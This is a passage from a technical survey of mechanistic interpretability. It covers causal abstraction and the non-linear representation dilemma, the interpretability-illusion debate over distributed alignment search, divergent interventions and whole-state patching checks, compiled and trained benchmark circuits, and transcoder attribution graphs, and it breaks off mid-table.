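Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows why. It computes the left comparison, D₁ = (x₁ = x₂), and separately computes the final answer, D₂, in one step from all four inputs. It then outputs D₂. The circuit has no variable for the right comparison, but anyone can recover it from the other two, because R = (D₁ = D₂). An alignment map can therefore re-express the pair (D₁, D₂) as

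(L, R) = (D₁, (D₁ = D₂)),

and its inverse turns (L, R) back into (L, (L = R)).

On the base (A, A, B, C), D₁ is true and D₂ is false, which the map converts to L true and R false. Replacing L with the source's value, false, and applying the inverse gives D₂ = (false = false), which is true. The circuit then outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. But the inverse of the map compared L with R, and the circuit only passed D₂ along.

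Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task, and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
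3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a separate neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, there is an alignment map under which every swap of the algorithm's variables has the predicted effect, provided the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1 if rounding error is ignored.

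The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Countably many inputs produce only countably many hidden states, and there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore encode each state so that any one coordinate identifies the whole state, and hence the input. The proof assigns one coordinate to each variable of the algorithm. Since that coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.

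Swapping the coordinate for L produces a code with one coordinate that identifies the source (D, E, F, F) and others that identify the base (A, A, B, C). No ordinary input produces such a mixed code, so the mathematician can choose which activations the inverse map assigns to it. The mixed code contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer, which is "true". The third assumption guarantees a state that makes the network output "true", and because small changes to that state do not alter the output, there are uncountably many such states. The inverse map sends each mixed code to a different unused state with the right output. The map is in effect a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an output.

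### Aligning untrained networks

An alignment map that exists in principle might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap, the linear map is a rotation, as in DAS, and the nonlinear map is a neural network in which every step is reversible.

The first experiment used an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to more than 99 per cent accuracy on the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons are no longer represented there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the conclusion about location depended on the choice of map. Even in an untrained MLP with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent.

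They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping this variable between sentences of different types should make the model choose the other name. With nonlinear maps, the swaps worked perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-weight models, which never learned the task.

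Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model at different points in training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout, including at step 0, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself.

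The theorem does not cover these results, because random networks violate its fifth assumption. Random networks also violate the definition of causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to produce the same outputs when there is no intervention. Checking ordinary accuracy alongside IIA would have ruled these networks out. That check cannot rule out a network that solves the task by a different algorithm, so a further experiment matters more for this case.

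Sutter and colleagues used a task whose answer is given by either of two equivalent formulas, (p and q) or (q and r), and q and (p or r), where p, q and r are equality comparisons. They trained some networks to use the first formula and others the second, by swapping activations during training and teaching the network to give the output that the chosen formula predicts. They then tested both formulas on each network. The table gives approximate IIA percentages for the second layer.

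| Formula the network learned | Same formula, linear map | Other formula, linear map | Other formula, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | 100 | 75 | Nearly 100 |
| q and (p or r) | 100 | 65 | 100 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but nonlinear maps barely distinguished the two algorithms. This is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the results from random networks, because each network here solved the task and the researchers knew which formula it had learned.

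### Limits of the result

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but does not guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. For example, IIA for the hypothesis that the MLP stores a copy of the first object stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, with all three kinds of map. The nonlinear map exceeded 99 per cent on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million. The hidden states did preserve the input, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

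In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the random 410-million-weight model. The trained model still aligned perfectly under a nonlinear map and fairly well under a linear one. The random model's map had evidently relied on particular names, whereas the trained model represented something about the order of the names that carried over to new ones.

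A failed search is weak evidence that no map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the random 31-million-weight model, progress stalled between steps 4,000 and 6,000, and then the error dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the model could not be aligned. The researchers also trained five versions of the largest model from different random starting points, and failed to align one that had learned the task. They attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

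### Triviality arguments in philosophy

Philosophers have met this problem in a simple theory of computation, which says that a physical object runs a program if its states can be matched, in order, to the program's states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is trivially easy to meet. If a program passes through three states while a rock passes through three distinct physical states, matching them in order makes the rock count as running the program.

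David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also give each component of the program's state its own component in the object, and that the object must behave correctly in situations that did not arise. A rock fails this test because nothing ensures that it would have gone through a different sequence if the program's input had been different. Geiger and colleagues observe that the theorem revives the triviality argument in a stronger form, since its alignment maps meet requirements of this kind by giving each variable its own coordinate and predicting the effect of every swap.

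Geiger and colleagues separate implementation from explanation. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of allowed maps, if some map in the class re-expresses the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. They accept that if every map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They see nothing wrong with this on a purely interventionist view, because the map gives complete control over the network's output in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

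Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in cases nobody has examined. Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell them apart. A list of the correct answers for shapes and faces would not help predict the child's answers for arrows. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to states that the system uses when it handles new inputs. They cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task.

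In this reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the mathematics but change what a successful alignment is supposed to establish. Researchers can test their proposal, which is an advantage over the appeal to "natural" mappings that some philosophers have made. Bare implementation remains trivial, however, so the claim "this network implements that algorithm" carries little information until someone says which maps were allowed. Geiger and colleagues' further claim that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments is too sweeping. Such networks learned the maps well in most of the experiments, although training failed for the hypothesis about the first object and in a few other cases, such as the random Pythia model tested on new names.

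### Restricting the alignment map

One option is to limit the map's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the simplest map that works carries some information about what the model has learned. But there is no agreed limit on complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the earlier debate over how powerful a probe may be. That debate produced control tasks and measures of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but it did not settle the question. A comparison with random networks gives a partial answer, because a map that aligns a random network as well as the trained one is too powerful.

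*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further restrictions on abstractions in general, as partial remedies. Researchers can require separate groups of low-level variables for separate high-level ones, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervene on several variables at once. If the first and third applied only after a nonlinear map, they would not block the construction in the theorem, because that construction already has separate coordinates and covers swaps of several variables.

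Testing on new inputs is more demanding if they differ in kind from the training data. In the experiment with two formulas, nonlinear maps fitted the wrong formula but still scored well on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. The test with new names separated the trained model from the random one, but it involved only one algorithm, so it could not show whether a rival would have generalised equally well. Other researchers have found many algorithms that fit one small network.

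The most common restriction is linearity, which has the best record in these experiments. Linear maps distinguished the two formulas and roughly tracked the Pythia model's progress. Another reason to expect them to work is that later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to reveal the comparisons in a network trained on the equality task, after looking at groups of neurons had failed to reveal them. In 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

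However, allowing only linear maps can exclude a correct account. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, and no rotation can separate them. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe the variables are encoded linearly. They admit that they cannot formally justify their own inclination to trust the linear results for Pythia.

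Requiring the map to be linear does not rule out every false match either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network's ordinary computation. For example, a language model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A map that combines them can make a swap of gender change the verb from singular to plural, even though the model does not use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

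## When a learned intervention creates its own effect

DAS trains its directions until the swaps have the predicted effect, so it may find directions that produce the right output without carrying the variable being tested. This can happen even when it swaps only one direction.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

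y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The input reaches the output through h₃. The value h₁ also varies with the input, but its weight is 0, so it is *causally disconnected*. The value h₂ has a weight of 2 but is 0 on every input, so it is *dormant*.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. The researcher could instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5, although h₃ has not changed. The difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, has changed h₂ to a value it never takes in an unpatched run. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

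The same thing can happen in an MLP layer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that records which of the two names in an indirect object sentence comes first. They used DAS to train one direction in the ninth layer's MLP and, for comparison, another in the residual stream just after that layer. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

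The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference and how often it switched the model's answer to the other name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the model on average no longer prefers either name.

| What was patched | Reduction (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
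| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without the part name movers ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction had a large effect even though patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect, as expected from the toy network. The residual direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of name position.

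Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They suggest this explains Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it, since an edit to one MLP's weights can activate a dormant direction much as a patch does.

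### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the term. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that clearly carries the input keeps 20 per cent of its effect.

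This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as is usual for patching, moves the output all the way to 5. The mixed direction does no worse, since its connected part keeps 40 per cent of the effect at the reduced length and all of it after rescaling. The test cannot distinguish the two directions because the toy network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues are therefore right that failing the test does not define an illusion, although the test can be more informative in an MLP with hundreds of output dimensions.

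Makelov and colleagues point out that one can rotate the toy network's axes so that the mixed direction carries the input and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of separate components, which seem to have different functions. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out, so that patching one stops them from cancelling. They think this unlikely, partly because the effect also appeared with random weights.

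Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects, since it counts lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50 per cent. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might have learned only to return the other fact's answer.

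The criticism of the factual experiment is fair, but the name-position experiment used new names and sentence templates for testing. A low rate of changed answers also doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect on the logits when the whole MLP had almost none. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation should cover only how a network processes its ordinary inputs, or also what its weights would do in other states. A route through a dormant direction belongs only in the broader explanation.

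### States outside the normal range

No input to the toy network produces the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create such states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also compared natural states with those produced by three common methods: adding a difference between averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and boundless DAS. With each method, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

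Such a divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Changing the state's component along a direction is also harmless if later layers respond only to the component's sign and the sign stays the same. Divergence is harmful, or what Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

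Their example is a small network that takes a state (a, b, c, d) and computes three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns the state to class A if the sum of the units is above 0. The experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn class B states into class A states.

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
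|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both altered states count as class A, but the first does so only because of u₃, which is never active on natural states. So although the intervention appears completely successful, we can infer little from the result about how the network normally recognises class A.

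Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered states back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In this example, both altered states become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network no longer assigns to class A. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect. However, the correction also removes the effect on the second state, which used only the normally active u₁. An average of natural states may not be natural, so this safeguard can reject too many effects.

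A divergent state may also cause *dormant behavioural changes*, which appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and an extra context value. Natural states lead to class C only when the context value exceeds 1, but the first altered state leads to it when the value exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values up to 0.75 would miss the change.

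Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. The penalty measures the distance between the swapped state and the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a simulated classification task, training on a version of the penalty alone gave directions that worked better on unfamiliar classes. But a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying harmful cases. They argue that harm depends on the claim under test, since a divergence that is irrelevant to a layer's output may matter to a claim about its individual neurons.

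### Parts that move the output more than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, even the direction they considered faithful had a larger effect than the entire residual stream that contains it, 140.7 per cent against 123.6. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigate whether such an excess comes from the network or from the objective used to train the intervention. They compare against *whole-state patching*, which copies the complete state at the same place. Because this method involves no training, it can transfer only what the network computed on the source input.

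Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. The measure here is the logit difference between the source's answer and the base's. To first order, meaning that the output responds in a straight line, adding a vector v to the state changes the output by w·v. If Δ is the sum of two perpendicular parts, p and q, then

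w·Δ = w·p + w·q.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the output by 1 and copying only its component along a learned direction moves it by 3, copying the rest must move it by −2. So a larger effect is not evidence that the learned direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so that whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w adds about (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of 1.207. The remainder, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207. The second coordinate is the same in both runs, but the learned patch changes it, which raises the effect above 1. If w is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, while patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion from the toy network, where the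 first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

When the output depends on the same direction for every pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. At that angle, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

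### Changing only the objective

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. A larger effect therefore lowers the loss even after the swap has reproduced the source's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that is lowest when the effect equals a chosen target.

The main comparison was at the *readout*, the last layer's output at the final position. The model's answer depends on the input only through this state, so copying it whole reproduces the source's output exactly. The squared error was measured against the resulting effect, T. The experiment covered fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included grammar, sentiment, factual recall and indirect objects. Optimization for each objective started from the same random directions.

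Some direction could produce an effect larger than T in 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of those, and its median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. With squared error, the effect was typically within 3 per cent of T. Since the network, the data and the starting directions were the same, this difference is strong evidence that the objective produced the excess at the readout.

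Testing on new inputs did not remove the excess. On new prompts about facts, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible. New inputs can expose a direction that has memorised its training examples, but not one that moves the output too far on every input. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, mainly because no direction could then exceed T.

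A single location in the network usually carries only part of the effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured whole-state patching separately at each location. They examined 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small (median 0.04T).

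Much of the excess came from changes in attention. When the experimenters held later attention weights at their base-run values, the total excess fell by 58 per cent, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state does not.

Training with squared error toward T also produced a larger effect inside the network than whole-state patching did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the target to the whole-state effect at each place, the learned effect came close to that target. The size of a learned effect therefore depends largely on the training target. But a direction trained to match the whole-state effect doesn't necessarily carry the variable, since many directions can produce an effect of the same size.

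### Re-examining CausalGym

CausalGym, a benchmark that Aryaman Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks methods for locating grammatical information by how strongly their interventions change the output. DAS ranked highest, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting this brought linear probes and differences between averages close to whole-state patching on those tasks. The error does not explain DAS's lead, because DAS stayed above whole-state patching and every other method on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran.

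They then rebuilt the benchmark's measurements for six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. Its advantage over whole-state patching at those places accounted for its entire lead, so the lead didn't come from finding better places. CausalGym also reports selectivity, the margin over a control task. By that measure, DAS was typically no better than whole-state patching except in the two smallest models.

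The comparison supported some of the benchmark's findings. Arora and colleagues had traced how Pythia-1b processes words such as "any", which need a negative word earlier in the sentence, and the same path appeared in the whole-state results. However, DAS also produced an effect at the negative word in later layers, where whole-state patching produced almost none.

### A three-step reporting check

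Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside a whole-state effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. Use the larger contribution as the reference, and report its margin of error.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about that place.
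3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows are for a film review containing "sweet" and "cherished", and the last is for a sentence about a doctor. Effects are given as multiples of T.

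| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 0.43 |

The learned interventions have a larger effect at "cherished" in layer 10 than at "sweet" in layer 8, but whole-state patching gives the opposite order. Attention accounts for nearly all of the excess effect at "cherished" but none of it at the readout, where the answer depends directly on the patched state.

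### What the first-order argument leaves out

The check compares measured effects, so it does not require the output to respond linearly, but the explanation of why a part can have a larger effect than the whole does assume a linear response. That explanation worked well at the readout, except in Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits. Inside the networks, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly because of attention, so the first-order prediction is not a reliable upper limit there.

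Effects also fail to add up when variables interact. In the equality task, with (A, A, B, C) as the base and (D, E, F, F) as the source, replacing the result of either comparison with its value from the source changes the output from false to true, but replacing both leaves it false. Each replacement alone has a larger effect than both together, even though neither one alone moves the output toward false.

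Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this difficulty by using tasks in which a successful swap should produce the source's own answer. In the equality example, whole-state patching has no effect, so applying the third step would mean rejecting a correct alignment. Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when copying the whole state should produce the intended answer.

Even then, the check does not settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, because a whole-state effect of zero could mean that two real signals cancel out. A misleading direction can also pass the check, which measures the size of an effect but not how it reaches the output. In the toy network, patching along the mixture of h₁ and h₂ moves the output from 1 to 5, exactly as copying the whole hidden state does, so the ratio is 1.

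## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

In a toy network, researchers can see from the weights that a direction is misleading. But nobody knows the whole mechanism of GPT-2 small, so when two methods find different circuits in it, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is wrong. They therefore also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. There they can check whether each finding is correct, and count the parts a method misses or wrongly includes.

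### Programs compiled into weights

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write the mechanism oneself. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that operates on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream.

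One example is the program in Shi and colleagues' tests that tracks the proportion of "x" tokens. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP sets one of the other two to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. An attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions and writes the result to the last dimension. On the sequence x, a, c, x, the MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the attention head writes 1, ½, ⅓, ½. A method's explanation is wrong if it attributes the averaging to the MLP.

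Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and variables that never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all the other weights fixed. They trained the compressed network to match the original's output at every layer as well as its final answer. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled network uses a separate dimension for each place in the sorted order, whereas the compressed one seems to store the place as a number along a single dimension. Compression thus kept the program's behaviour but changed how the network represents a variable, so the program no longer describes the network's internals exactly.

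Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method and not as full validation.

### Networks trained to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the programs but trained the weights. They started from *interchange intervention training*, which trains a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiment with two formulas. This method places no constraint on components outside the circuit. Suppose one component computes 3x + 2, as the algorithm specifies, while two components outside the circuit add x and −x to the output. Swapping the first component has the predicted effect because the other two cancel. But swapping either of those two alone changes the output, so the proposed circuit is not the whole mechanism.

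Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped a component outside the circuit. They used this method to build 86 small transformers, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They trained the 16 main models until every swap in the validation data, inside or outside the circuit, had the intended result.

Mean ablation confirmed that only the circuit's components mattered, but zero ablation did not. This does not prove that the circuits are wrong, because the training lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. The known circuits are therefore a reliable reference for interventions that swap or average activations, but not for every intervention.

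When the circuit is known, researchers can score a method on whether it finds the right connections, as one part of MIB does, as well as on how well those connections reproduce the behaviour. On the 16 main models, ACDC ranked the true connections significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

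This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Training to perfect scores left very small gradients, which could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one small task, so the benchmark is of little use for evaluating methods such as SAEs that look for many overlapping features.

Researchers can use known programs to test claims about components' roles as well as their locations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives language models 84 circuits with known source programs and asks them to work out what each component does. The source programs provide the correct roles for 163 components.

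### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Known mechanisms are especially useful for checking methods that describe a substitute for the network. Whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation vector from itself, a *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of *features* of which only a few are active at once. A transcoder is therefore a candidate account of how the MLP computes its output, but it can match that output through a different computation.

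Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the features there and the predicted MLP output are

a_l = f(E_l x_l) and ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a_1 + … + D_{l→l} a_l.

The matrices E_l and D_{k→l} are learned, and f sets small values to zero. Training minimises the prediction error summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features.

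Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was very confident. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that how well a transcoder reproduces one MLP's output can diverge from how well the whole network behaves with the substitutes in place. *DifFRACT* (2026) measures both in an image generator by substituting 32 transcoders at once and generating complete images.

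To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back as constants and hold the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

An *attribution graph* describes this adjusted substitute. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value a·w, where a is the activation of s and w is how much one unit of s raises the input to t. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input. Because attention stays fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

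### Checking the graphs against the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis until an intervention tests it. In this test, the experimenter changes the transcoder's features inside the original model and measures that model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, by reversing the sign of groups of features. The graph had one route for the final digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. On the digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a feature for that combination, which promoted answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for either final digit disrupted the digit route but left the size routes mostly intact, as expected from the graph.

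The graph was better at predicting which route an intervention would disturb than at predicting the resulting number. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the output from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the output was 91.

Across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. A broader test applied the same perturbation to the original model and the substitute. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, so the substitute predicts a perturbation's immediate effects better than its eventual ones.

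Some of the agreement is nearly automatic. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature's input follows from the same linear weights that define the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if a graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of whether the account is right. The informative test is whether C and the output then change as predicted. The experimenters also usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest, so these tests were coarser than the graphs.

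### A substitute that memorises

A toy model shows how a transcoder can match a network and still get its mechanism wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, begins with a network that computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ).

Each input has its own pair of neurons and affects only its own output. Most inputs are zero on any given example. A transcoder trained on data like this recovers the neurons almost exactly.

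Olah then repeated one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to p as a whole and wrote p to the output. It also rotated the features for the first three inputs so that they no longer responded to p. As a result, p activated one feature instead of three, which lowered the sparsity penalty.

A network with three non-negative inputs illustrates the effect. Feature i is max(0, xᵢ minus the other two inputs) and writes only to yᵢ. The extra feature is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes to all three outputs.

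| Input | Original output | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|
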